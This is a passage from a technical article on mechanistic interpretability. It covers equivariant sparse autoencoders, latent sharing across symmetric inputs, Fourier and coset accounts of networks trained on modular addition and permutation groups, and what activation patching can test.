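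Their advantage was largest when the probe could use only one latent. This one-latent test favors an invariant dictionary if a feature counts as present in every pose. An ordinary latent that detects one of four equally common poses without error has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4. Four such latents, one for each pose, could together reach an F1 score of 1, so the test with four latents is fairer to an ordinary dictionary.

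The choice of reference version also matters. Erdogan and Lucic repeated the experiment with a randomly chosen reference direction for each feature, using five random seeds. The results varied more and were slightly worse. They explain that directions from different families are then less close to perpendicular, which makes them harder to separate. With the latent invariance loss, the averages were:

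| True features | Reconstruction error | Recovery | Detection with one latent | Detection with four latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.825 | 0.636 | 0.930 |
| 16 | 0.095 | 0.878 | 0.729 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.093 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.630 |

When the number of features increases from 16 to 32, the reconstruction error falls slightly but every other measure gets worse. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error alone would therefore lead to the wrong choice.

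### Shapes in four quadrants

The synthetic images contain one of eight shapes in each quadrant. Two of the shapes look the same after a half turn and have two orientations, and the other six have four. Erdogan and Lucic trained a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network to reproduce the images, and also used the pretrained vision transformer. They then tested whether probes could answer 180 yes-or-no questions about an image from the autoencoder's reconstruction:

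| Question | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Does the image contain this shape? | 8 |
| Does it contain this shape in this orientation? | 28 |
| Does it contain this shape in this quadrant? | 32 |
| Does it contain this shape in this quadrant and orientation? | 112 |

They truncated the reconstructions to between 1 and 16 components and trained boosted decision trees on these. For the questions that combine shape, quadrant and orientation, the answer is no for 97 per cent of the images. A probe that always answered no would be 97 per cent accurate, so they report F1 scores.

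The following scores are averages over the three networks and three seeds, for autoencoders with eight active latents and reconstructions truncated to 16 components:

| Group and task | Ordinary | Ordinary, four times as wide | Latent invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, shape | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.868 |
| C4, shape and orientation | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| C4, shape and quadrant | 0.629 | 0.609 | 0.659 |
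| C4, all three | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.731 |
| D4, shape | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.859 |
| D4, shape and orientation | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.836 |
| D4, shape and quadrant | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.599 |
| D4, all three | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.616 |

Archetypal autoencoders, which build their decoder directions from representative activation vectors, scored lower than ordinary autoencoders on all eight rows, in both their normal and wide versions. The gaps were larger with only one component. For shape and orientation under C4, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.081 and the latent invariance version scored 0.465.

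None of the three losses was clearly best. With eight active latents, latent invariance had the highest score in just over half of the 40 combinations of group, task and truncation. With four active latents, canonical reconstruction was usually best on the D4 tasks. Scores for the three losses mostly differed by less than 0.02, which is about the size of the uncertainty on many of them.

### How much of the gain comes from the known pose?

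Under D4, the latent invariance version gains 0.28 over the wide ordinary autoencoder on questions about orientation, but only 0.01 on questions about shape alone. The wide ordinary autoencoder is better on questions about shape and quadrant. Since the advantage is concentrated in orientation questions, something specific to orientation seems to be helping.

The reconstruction method may explain this. Erdogan and Lucic use the known operation that produced each image to choose the matrix for the last step. The reconstruction given to the probe therefore contains the pose, without the latents having to encode it. If all four shapes turn with the image, the pose alone gives the orientation of every shape. An ordinary autoencoder has to encode the orientation in its few active latents.

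Their first version supports this explanation. When the probes read the latents instead of the reconstructions, scores dropped on questions that depend on orientation, as Erdogan and Lucic expected. The latents had lost the pose, and the matrix restored it. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary autoencoder's probe the operation as an extra input.

In other settings the operation may be unknown. A microscope image of a blood cell, for example, has no natural upright position. The encoder can still compute its latents, but the decoder can't reconstruct the original activations without the pose. Winter and colleagues' autoencoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the operation.

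Some of the equivariant autoencoders' advantage in the first version could also have come from their more powerful encoders, which had two layers and 512 hidden neurons, while the ordinary autoencoders had linear encoders. In the later experiments, all the autoencoders had two-layer encoders.

### Galaxies and blood cells

The scientific datasets are better for testing what the latents contain, because their labels don't depend on orientation. A spiral galaxy is still a spiral galaxy after a quarter turn, so knowing the pose does not reveal the label. The galaxy dataset has four labels and the blood cell dataset has 18, all equally common. The probe for both was logistic regression.

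The galaxy network was trained on a million images and fine-tuned on another 170,000. Erdogan and Lucic took 256-dimensional activations from its middle layer and treated the vector at each image position as a separate input. For the blood cells, they used a vision transformer trained on more than 380,000 images from 13 datasets and took the vector of its summary token, which collects information from the whole image.

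They report that equivariant autoencoders can also find more useful features in real scientific data, despite worse reconstructions. This supports the method more strongly than the orientation questions do, since the gain must come from something other than the pose. A plausible explanation is that a probe needs fewer examples if a pattern always activates the same latent. If each of eight poses has its own latent, the probe has to learn eight weights, each from an eighth of the examples.

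### Why better probes can go with worse reconstructions

The rebuilt activation has two sources of error. The dictionary may reproduce the reference activation imperfectly, and the matrix may move it to the wrong place. Writing $\hat{h}$ for the decoded vector, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert h(g^p x) - M^p\hat{h} \rVert \le \lVert h(g^p x) - M^p h(x) \rVert + \lVert M^p\big(h(x) - \hat{h}\big) \rVert.$$

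The first term on the right depends only on the network and the matrix, so improving the dictionary cannot reduce it. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't have this term, because it can learn the activations of each pose separately. It can achieve a lower reconstruction error with latents that each describe a small part of one pose.

A probe needs only the part of the activation that distinguishes the labels, so a dictionary can reconstruct the rest less accurately and still improve the probe. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction quality should not be a key measure of interpretability when the data have symmetries.

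The trade-off applies only to networks in which one matrix fits well and tasks that benefit from pooling the poses. On shape and quadrant under D4, a wider ordinary dictionary did better. If the matrix fits badly, the reconstruction could also lose information the probe uses.

### Imposed and discovered sharing

The training penalises the autoencoder when it treats versions of an input differently, so a high sharing score afterwards mainly shows that the training worked. None of these results shows that the original networks share features between orientations. To show that, the sharing would have to appear without such a penalty, or the network's own behaviour would have to confirm it.

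The encoder can create the invariance itself. A linear latent can be invariant only if its encoder direction meets the condition derived earlier, but an encoder with two layers has more freedom. For example, it could compute the invariant for adjacent corners described earlier from only the nine numbers for one player's marks in tic-tac-toe, even though none of those numbers is itself the invariant.

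An equivariant autoencoder should therefore have two baselines, one trained on the raw inputs and one on the activations of a network with random weights. If the baselines match the autoencoder's sharing scores and probe accuracy on unseen orbits, the result reflects the data and the encoder. A linear encoder narrows the gap between what the autoencoder finds and what the network represents, but may be unable to satisfy the loss.

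Low sharing in an ordinary dictionary is not strong evidence either. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) analyses autoencoders for two kinds of data, such as images and text, in which the same $n$ concepts have different directions. In the limit where concepts are very rarely active, a dictionary with at least $2n$ latents minimises the reconstruction loss, to leading order, by using separate latents for each kind. The result would also apply to two poses of a feature, as long as rotation changes the feature's direction. With fewer latents than directions, some latents have to cover several directions, and symmetric inputs may share them because the dictionary is too small.

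To learn about the network, we need measurements that don't depend on the dictionary's width or its loss.

### Testing the matrix on new inputs

Lenc and Vedaldi note that whenever a representation is invertible, there is some map from an input's representation to that of its transformed copy. This map decodes the representation, transforms the image and encodes the result. The hypothesis is informative because it also requires the map to be simple and the same for every input.

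A linear map can fit well without being informative, because a large matrix can memorise its training data. Suppose each activation vector has 256 entries and the map is fitted to 64 orbits of four images each. If the 256 vectors are linearly independent, some matrix sends each one exactly to the vector for the next quarter turn, and its fourth power is the identity, as it should be for a rotation. This is true even if the network treats the four orientations as unrelated. In practice, Lenc and Vedaldi found that an unregularised map with about a million parameters badly overfitted when trained on 1,000 images.

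The test images therefore have to come from orbits that were not used for fitting. For D4, the two matrices should also satisfy $R^2 = I$ and $RMR = M^{-1}$. The second equation is an additional check because training the matrices separately doesn't enforce it.

A control transformation shows how much of the fit is specific to the symmetry. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on images, with a loss that encouraged equivariance under left-right reflection. They then fitted linear maps on 100,000 samples of noise and tested them on another 100,000, for both that reflection and an up-down one that the loss did not mention. The table gives the median relative errors after the first layer for networks with a tanh activation function:

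| Network | Left-right reflection | Up-down reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| Classifier | 0.077 | 0.48 |

The control error is much lower in the autoencoder than in the classifier. Reproducing an image is equivariant under any reflection, so an autoencoder may become partly equivariant even when training does not encourage it. This is another reason not to generalise from the convolutional autoencoder's fit of 0.993 to networks with other tasks. For a board game, a suitable control is a rearrangement of squares that is not a symmetry of the rules, with its own fitted matrix.

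The left-right error also depends on where in the network researchers fit the map. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the autoencoder's error was 0.40 after the first activation function but 0.11 after the next linear layer. This is because GELU satisfies $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x) = x$. A pair of neurons can therefore pass a signal through unchanged, but only the next layer can combine their outputs to recover it.

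### When a linear map fits badly

A poor linear fit doesn't disprove equivariance. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gives an exact counterexample using all 65,536 binary 4 × 4 images. It applies a filter whose output rotates with the image, then a readout that includes squares of combinations of the filter's outputs. The readouts of an image and its rotated copy each determine the other exactly. But the square of a sum contains products of different entries, which a matrix cannot produce from the readout, so the best fitted matrices left a relative error of about 0.7.

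Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't require a fitted map. It calculates how similar each pair of images is in the network's activations, does the same for the turned copies, and compares the two sets of similarities. If the operation acts on the activations as a rotation or reflection, it preserves all these similarities and the CKA is 1. In the counterexample the CKA was 0.74, compared with 0.007 for a filter without the quarter-turn symmetry.

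They also applied the measure to networks without built-in equivariance. On one point-cloud task, 1 − CKA was 0.46 for an untrained perceptron, 0.042 after ordinary training and 0.009 after training on rotated data. These tests used no dictionary, so the change came from the network. Rotated training data had a similar effect on most of their other tasks, but not on adding colour to images.

High CKA doesn't identify the rule that relates the two sets of activations or imply that they share latents. CKA is 1 even when each orientation has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and rotation permutes these directions. As a baseline, Schlesinger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that each image was compared with the turned copy of another. The same shuffle can serve as a baseline for the fit of $M$.

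### Testing shared latents on the original network

A matrix that fits new inputs well describes only how activations change, and the network may not use the features that change predictably. Lenc and Vedaldi avoided this problem by training the layer they inserted into AlexNet to minimise the classification error at the output. Errors in directions that don't affect later layers are therefore not penalised.

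The same idea applies to a shared latent with decoder direction $d_i$. On an input turned by $p$ quarter turns, the matching direction is $M^p d_i$. Researchers can remove the latent's contribution along that direction and run the remaining layers. In a network that chooses tic-tac-toe moves, removing a latent for "X in a corner" should change the move probabilities on the original board and change those of the corresponding squares on the turned board by the same amounts. If the removal has an effect only in the reference orientation, or no more effect than removing an equally large contribution along a random direction, the loss has created a latent that the network doesn't use across orientations.

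## What does a shared latent mean in modular arithmetic and other groups?

Networks that add numbers modulo $n$ are small enough for researchers to work out what most of their neurons compute. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $n - 1$ and has to output the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $n$. For $n = 12$, this works like a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. With board positions, it was hard to separate a code for the orbit from other things that symmetric inputs share. In modular addition, the orbit of an input determines its correct answer, and the answer determines the orbit.

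### Symmetries that keep the sum

The table applies several operations to the pair (1, 3) with $n = 12$.

| Operation | Resulting pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 4 |
| Swap the two numbers | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Add 5 to the first number and subtract 5 from the second | (6, 10) | 4 |
| Multiply both numbers by 5 | (5, 3) | 8 |
| Add 5 to the first number only | (6, 3) | 9 |

A shift adds $t$ to one number and subtracts it from the other. Applying the $n$ shifts to a pair gives all $n$ pairs with the same sum, so the $n^2$ pairs form $n$ orbits, one for each answer. Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't merge any orbits, because it has the same effect on that pair as a shift by $b - a$.

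In modular addition, a latent that depends only on the sum has the same activation on a pair (a, b), on the swapped pair (b, a), and on every shifted pair (a + k, b − k). If these pairs share many latents, that may therefore mean only that the network has computed the answer. On game boards, a control from another orbit could have the same correct answer, but modular addition has no such control because all pairs with the same sum are in the same orbit.

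The swap alone is easier to test. Researchers can compare (1, 3) with (3, 1) and use (6, 10) as the control, since it has the same modular sum but different numbers. The test works only if the network handles its two inputs separately. If it uses the same embedding for both inputs and adds the two vectors, it gets the same result for (1, 3) and (3, 1), so the sharing score is 1 even before training.

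Multiplying both numbers by $u$ changes the sum from $s$ to $us$. The multiplier has to be a unit, a number with no common factor with $n$ other than 1, because otherwise no second multiplication could undo the first. The units modulo 12 are 1, 5, 7 and 11. Multiplying by these units groups the twelve sums into six classes: {0}, {6}, {3, 9}, {4, 8}, {2, 10} and {1, 5, 7, 11}. If $n$ is prime, there are only two classes, 0 and everything else, so a latent that depends only on the sum and is invariant under all units can indicate at most whether the sum is 0.

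### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers trained on modular addition learn to place the numbers on a circle and add their angles. The networks solve the task this way after grokking, a pattern in which they first memorise their training examples and only much later, abruptly, start to answer new ones correctly.

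For a frequency $k$, let $\omega_k = 2\pi k/n$. The embedding turns $a$ into the point $(\cos \omega_k a, \sin \omega_k a)$ and does the same for $b$. Later layers combine the two points with the identity

$$\cos \omega_k(a+b) = \cos \omega_k a \cos \omega_k b - \sin \omega_k a \sin \omega_k b$$

and the corresponding one for the sine. The output then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

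$$\sum_k \cos \omega_k(a + b - c),$$

where $k$ runs over the few frequencies that the network uses. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

A single frequency would identify the answer, but by a small margin. With $n = 113$, the best wrong candidate would score 0.9985 and the correct answer 1. A second frequency puts that candidate at a different angle from the correct answer, which lowers its total score.

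Any function of a number modulo $n$ is a combination of sines and cosines, so the weights always have a Fourier description. For a prime $p$, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) writes out this Fourier basis, which has one constant function and a cosine and a sine for each of $(p-1)/2$ frequencies. Interestingly, a few of these frequencies are enough. In further training runs, Nanda, Chan and colleagues found three or four key frequencies per network. Removing them from the output scores reduced accuracy to below chance, while removing all the others improved it.

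The frequencies differed between runs. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) offers an explanation based on idealised training. The distribution of random starting weights is symmetric across the nonconstant frequencies, and training preserves this symmetry, so the frequency that comes to dominate each neuron depends on chance.

The architecture can matter too. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained one transformer and two multilayer perceptrons on addition modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5 per cent of the squared size of the transformer's embedding and about 75 per cent for the perceptrons. The perceptrons shared two main frequencies, 6 and 21, but the transformer used 0, 16, 29, 32 and 34. (Frequency 0 is the constant function, so it carries no information about the number.) So two networks can solve the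 same task with the same method and still share few latents.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found similar structure in networks that read the numbers one after the other. *Assign and Add* (2026) also found it in a model for a larger task that includes addition, where one neuron's input, plotted for every pair of numbers, almost perfectly matched the theoretical pattern for frequency 11.

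These frequencies determine which symmetries a matrix can represent. Adding $t$ to one input rotates each circle by the angle $\omega_k t$, which a rotation matrix can do. Multiplying both inputs by $u$ changes frequency $k$ to $ku$. In the transformer above, doubling the inputs changes frequency 16 to 32, which the network also uses, but it changes 32 to 64, which is equivalent to 33 up to sign modulo 97 and isn't among the main frequencies. No matrix can produce a missing frequency from the others. The network can therefore answer every question correctly, and so behave equivariantly under multiplication, without a linear map from its activations on a pair to those on the multiplied pair.

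### Same sum, different activations

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* credits Zhong and colleagues (2023) with identifying two representations that networks use for this task, the "clock" and the "pizza". A clock network multiplies sines and cosines as in the identity above. A pizza network starts by adding the two points on the circle. Leaving out the subscript of $\omega_k$, their sum is

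$$2\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The direction of this vector gives half the angle of the answer, but its length depends on the difference between the inputs. With $n = 12$, the pairs (2, 2) and (5, 11) both sum to 4. At frequency 1, the numbers in the first pair are at the same point on the circle and give a vector of length 2, while those in the second are at opposite points and cancel. A latent that reads this circle could be active on the first pair but would get no signal from the second.

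Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, discuss how this affects the output. ReLU neurons with evenly spread phases give candidate $c$ a score proportional to

$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos \omega(a+b-c).$$

The first factor doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but for some pairs it makes the margin very small, so the network needs other frequencies to cover those pairs. At frequency 2, for instance, the numbers 5 and 11 are at the same point.

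For an autoencoder on such a layer, two pairs from one orbit can therefore have different top latents even though the network answers both correctly. The overlap should also vary regularly with $a - b$, which researchers could check by plotting the sharing score against this difference.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) gives an idea of the features that a decomposition of these activations can contain. It applies a method other than a sparse autoencoder to a transformer for addition modulo 113, records each feature on all 12,769 pairs, and labels it with its frequencies in both inputs. Often a feature depends on either the sum or the difference of the inputs, and sometimes a product of two cosines or two sines describes it more simply. These types respond differently to the symmetries:

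| Feature | After a swap | After a shift by $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\cos \omega(a+b)$ | Same | Same |
| $\cos \omega(a-b)$ | Same | Changes, because the difference grows by $2t$ |
| $\sin \omega(a-b)$ | Reverses its sign | Changes |
| $\cos \omega a \cos \omega b$ | Same | Changes |

Three of the four are invariant under the swap, but only the first depends on the sum alone. So a latent shared by (1, 3) and (3, 1) is weak evidence that a layer has computed the sum, while one shared by (1, 3) and all its shifted versions is much stronger evidence.

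### How an autoencoder divides a circle

A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it, but a sparse autoencoder usually uses more than two latents for it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. Each latent was active on its own arc, and dividing the circle more finely slightly reduced the loss.

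The sparsity penalty explains part of this. With four latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, reconstructing a point halfway between two of them takes both. As in the earlier example of rotated coordinates, the penalty is higher than for a single latent pointing straight at that point.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined activations that represent the days of the week, a natural example of counting modulo 7, and found that latents also specialised in particular days. TopK autoencoders tended to divide the space by angle, while those with an L1 penalty (the sum of activations used earlier) tended to divide it with straight boundaries.

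To see what this does to the sharing score, suppose a layer has already computed the sum $s$ on a circle of frequency $k$. A latent that points to the angle $\varphi$ and has the threshold $\tau$ has the activation

$$f(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\omega_k s - \varphi) - \tau\big).$$

Let $n = 12$ and $k = 1$, so that neighbouring sums are 30 degrees apart, and let the dictionary have one latent for each of the twelve angles. With a threshold of 0.8, each latent is active at its own angle and the two next to it, because the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87 and that of 60 degrees is 0.5. Every sum then activates three latents. The sharing score is 1 for two pairs with the same sum, 0.5 if their sums differ by one, 0.2 if they differ by two, and 0 otherwise. Different orbits share latents because they are close on the circle.

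In a smaller dictionary, the scores can be more misleading. With the four latents at right angles to one another and a threshold of 0.4, sums 1 and 2 both activate the latents at 0 and 90 degrees, so their sharing score is 1 although the answers differ. The sums differ only in how strongly they activate those two latents (0.47 and 0.10 for sum 1, 0.10 and 0.47 for sum 2).

### When an arc is also a coset

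A subgroup is a subset of a group that forms a group by itself. In addition modulo 12, the set {0, 3, 6, 9} is a subgroup, since adding any two of its members gives another member. Adding a fixed number to every member of a subgroup gives a coset. The three cosets of {0, 3, 6, 9} are the subgroup itself, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}, and they divide the twelve numbers into equal parts.

The latents in the next table all have a threshold of 0.8 and point to the angle of sum 0. They differ only in frequency.

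| Frequency | Distinct angles | Sums that activate the latent | Coset of a subgroup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11, 0, 1 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 0, 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0, 4, 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 12 | 0, 5, 7 | No |
| 6 | 2 | All even sums | Yes |

At frequency 4, each step from one sum to the next is a 120-degree turn around the circle, so sums 0, 3, 6 and 9 land on the same point and the latent responds equally to all four. This happens only because the network uses a frequency that shares a factor with 12, but a researcher who saw the latent respond to these four sums might conclude that the network works with cosets.

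At frequency 1, the latent is active on three neighbouring sums, which do not form a coset. The frequency-5 latent is active on 0, 5 and 7. These sums are neighbours on the frequency-5 circle, where they are at 0, 30 and −30 degrees, even though they aren't consecutive numbers. Researchers therefore have to sort the sums by their angle at the right frequency to recognise an arc.

The sums that activate a latent also depend on its threshold. If the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the frequency-2 latent also accepts the points 60 degrees to either side and responds to sums 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 and 11. This set is a union of three cosets of {0, 6} but is not itself a coset.

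The ambiguity disappears when $n$ is prime, because the size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, so the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group. Every nonzero frequency then puts all $n$ sums at different angles, and a latent that responds to several sums is responding to one or more arcs. Networks trained on a prime modulus, such as 97 or 113, are therefore a useful comparison for any claim about cosets.

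### Cosets and representations of permutations

Permutation groups have many more subgroups. A permutation rearranges a list, and the group of all permutations of $n$ objects, called $S_n$, has 24 members for four objects and 120 for five. Combining two permutations means applying one after the other. The order usually matters, so each subgroup has two kinds of coset, depending on whether the extra permutation is applied before or after the members of the subgroup.

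*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in $S_4$. The six permutations that leave 4 in the fourth place form a subgroup. Combining them with a swap of the first and fourth places gives, in one order, the six permutations with 4 in the first place and, in the other order, the six with 1 in the fourth place. These two sets are cosets of the subgroup, and membership in either depends only on where one number ends up.

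A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every member $g$, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. The rotations of the circles in the addition networks are an example, because rotating by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$ is the same as rotating by the angle for $a + b$.

For $S_5$, each permutation has a 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges five coordinates. All these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so we can split off its direction, leaving a four-dimensional representation. This representation is irreducible, meaning we can't split it any further. Another irreducible representation, the sign, has only one dimension. It assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations, compared with 156 subgroups.

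### Two accounts of the same neurons

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks trained to combine permutations do so by multiplying matrices. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the network turns the inputs $x$ and $y$ into $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ and uses its ReLU neurons to compute the product $\rho(xy)$. It then scores each candidate $z$ by the trace of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$, which is largest when $z = xy$. The main evidence was that each neuron's weights are combinations of the matrix entries of a single irreducible representation.

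Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer and separate embeddings for the left and right inputs, but came to a different conclusion. They found that each input's contribution to a neuron before ReLU was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. In their account, the network combines permutations by computing which cosets the product belongs to, without any matrix multiplication.

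In one example, a neuron detects whether the product of two permutations sends 1 to 5. One permutation sends 1 to some number $i$, and the other sends $j$ to 5, so the product sends 1 to 5 exactly when $i = j$. The neuron assigns the levels 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of $i$ and the opposite levels to the values of $j$. It then adds the two levels, which cancel when $i = j$.

Of the 25 combinations of $i$ and $j$, five give a total of zero, ten a positive total and ten a negative one. ReLU sets the negative totals to zero, so if the neuron is active, the product does not send 1 to 5, but if it is inactive, the product may or may not do so. A second neuron with reversed signs is active in the ten negative cases. Knowing whether the product sends each starting position to each final position, which takes 25 yes-or-no answers, is enough to identify any permutation in $S_5$.

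Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. In 126 of them, removing all neurons that didn't follow cosets left accuracy unchanged, and in the other two it fell to 98 and 99 per cent. They then altered the networks in ways whose effects can be predicted from the coset account. Wu and colleagues later repeated the alterations on networks that add modulo 53, which cannot use a coset method because 53 is prime.

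| Change to the network | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left contribution only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
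| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects have the same direction in both groups. Stander and colleagues considered the drop in loss with the absolute value especially telling, because the matrix account doesn't predict it. But the loss also fell in the addition networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain the drop with the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$. In the circuit they propose, the contributions of the $x/2$ terms add up to zero at the output, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the signal. The experiments could have refuted the coset account and did not, but they provide little evidence for it.

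### Vectors that the group rearranges

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. Within an irreducible representation, the networks use a finite set of vectors, which they call a ρ-set, that the matrices $\rho(g)$ only rearrange. For the four-dimensional representation of $S_5$, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors. The corresponding set for $S_4$ forms the corners of a tetrahedron. The three points of the frequency-4 circle in the earlier example are also a ρ-set, because adding a number modulo 12 only rearranges them.

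Each neuron belongs to an ordered pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ from the set, and all neurons in a circuit use the same fixed vector $a$. The neuron's activation is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^\top \rho(x)\,a - a^\top \rho(y)\,b'\big],$$

and its output weight for the candidate $z$ is $-b^\top \rho(z)\,b'$. In the neuron that tests whether the product sends 1 to 5, the levels 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 play the role of the products of $a$ with the five vectors.

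The stabiliser of $b$ is the set of all $g$ with $\rho(g)b = b$. Two permutations in the same coset of this stabiliser move $b$ to the same vector, so any neuron computed from that vector has the same value for both. The neuron is therefore constant on cosets because it uses a representation with a small set of vectors. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup and uses a single irreducible representation must come from a ρ-set.

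So latents with coset-like activity would fit either account. The size of the ρ-set, however, explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional irreducible representations of $S_5$ much more often than the other, which neither of the earlier accounts explained. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the representation learned more often and ten for the other. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons in the first case and 100 in the second.

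The circuit also shows why inputs with the same answer need not share latents. Replacing $x$ by $xg$ and $y$ by $g^{-1}y$ keeps the product the same, as a shift does in modular addition. Suppose the original inputs give $i = 1$ and $j = 2$ in the neuron with five levels. The total is 4 − 2 = 2, so the neuron is active. If $g$ swaps 1 and 2, the new inputs give $i = 2$ and $j = 1$, so the total is −2 and the neuron is inactive.

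The neurons do form an equivariant family under a different operation. Multiplying $x$ by $g$ on the left changes the answer from $xy$ to $gxy$. In the formula, this has the same effect as replacing $b$ by $\rho(g^{-1})b$, another vector in the set, so it only permutes the neurons' activations. The output sums over all the neurons, so its score for $z$ depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z$ is correct. An autoencoder with one latent per neuron could therefore have low sharing within an orbit, although the matching procedure for equivariant families would succeed across orbits.

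### How much of each network do the accounts explain?

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning each into a proof of accuracy. For each account, they built an ideal network that follows it exactly and calculated the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score. They also calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must answer correctly. The share of input pairs that meet this condition is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

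They applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The coset account guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. The ρ-set account guaranteed close to 100 per cent for about half of them and 0 per cent for most of the others, averaging 50.4 per cent. Directly checking all 14,400 input pairs took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, compared with 0.75 seconds for the ρ-set proof.

A guarantee of 0 per cent doesn't refute an account. The coset account specifies little about how large a neuron's values should be, so the proof had to use the worst case for anything left unspecified. For the ρ-set account, Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found networks that did not fit. In some, the vector $a$ differed between neurons, and in others, neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The networks that did not fit made up 45 per cent of those for $S_5$ and 78 per cent of those for $A_5$,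 the group of even permutations of five objects.

All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including those whose method remained partly unexplained, had neurons that followed cosets and used single irreducible representations. So even if every latent in a dictionary matched a coset, we would still be uncertain how the network combines the latents.

### Do cosets add anything to the representations?

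Experiments posted on an online forum in 2026, without peer review, compared the accounts on two groups with 104 members each. One is the dihedral group, the rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon, and the other is the dicyclic group. Their irreducible representations have the same traces, so a measurement based only on traces can't distinguish the groups, but their subgroups differ.

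The experimenter trained one-layer transformers with 138 random seeds for each group. For 105 of these seeds, the networks for both groups generalised. A linear probe then predicted which coset of a subgroup contained the product, and a control made the same prediction from only the irreducible representations the network mainly used. On average, the probe did no better than the control for either group. The probe also showed no clear advantage in a fully connected network tested with 31 seeds.

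We would expect this null result under the ρ-set account, because the representations already contain information about cosets. But the test covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. For permutations of more than four objects, the only normal subgroup besides the trivial one and the whole group is the group of even permutations. Most of the neurons that Stander and colleagues describe use other subgroups, so the experiment did not test a central part of their account.

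A second measurement estimated how much more the full matrices explain about the network's outputs than their traces alone do. The two groups did not differ significantly with 27 seeds ($p = 0.25$), but they did with 105 ($p = 0.0019$), in the opposite direction from the experimenter's prediction. Neither measurement tested whether the networks use this information.

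## Which interventions tell the readings apart?

The simplest intervention on a shared latent tells us almost nothing. Take a tic-tac-toe board $x$, its quarter turn $gx$, and a latent with activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$. Copying the latent's value from $x$ into the activations on $gx$ gives

$$h(gx) + \big(f(x) - f(gx)\big)\,d.$$

If the latent has the value 3.0 on both boards, the bracket is zero and the patch does not change the network's computation. This is true whether the latent encodes the orbit, the number of marks or the wording of the prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, state the general rule that a patch along a direction can change the output only if the two inputs differ along it.

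Copying can still refute a reading when the values differ. Suppose the latent is 3.0 on $x$ and 2.2 on $gx$, and copying the value from one to the other changes the move. The difference then carried information, perhaps about the pose, so the latent does not encode the orbit alone. Causal scrubbing, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) relates to activation patching, similarly uses replacements that should preserve behaviour. But to learn what a shared latent contributes, we need a donor from another orbit.

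### Predicting the result of a patch

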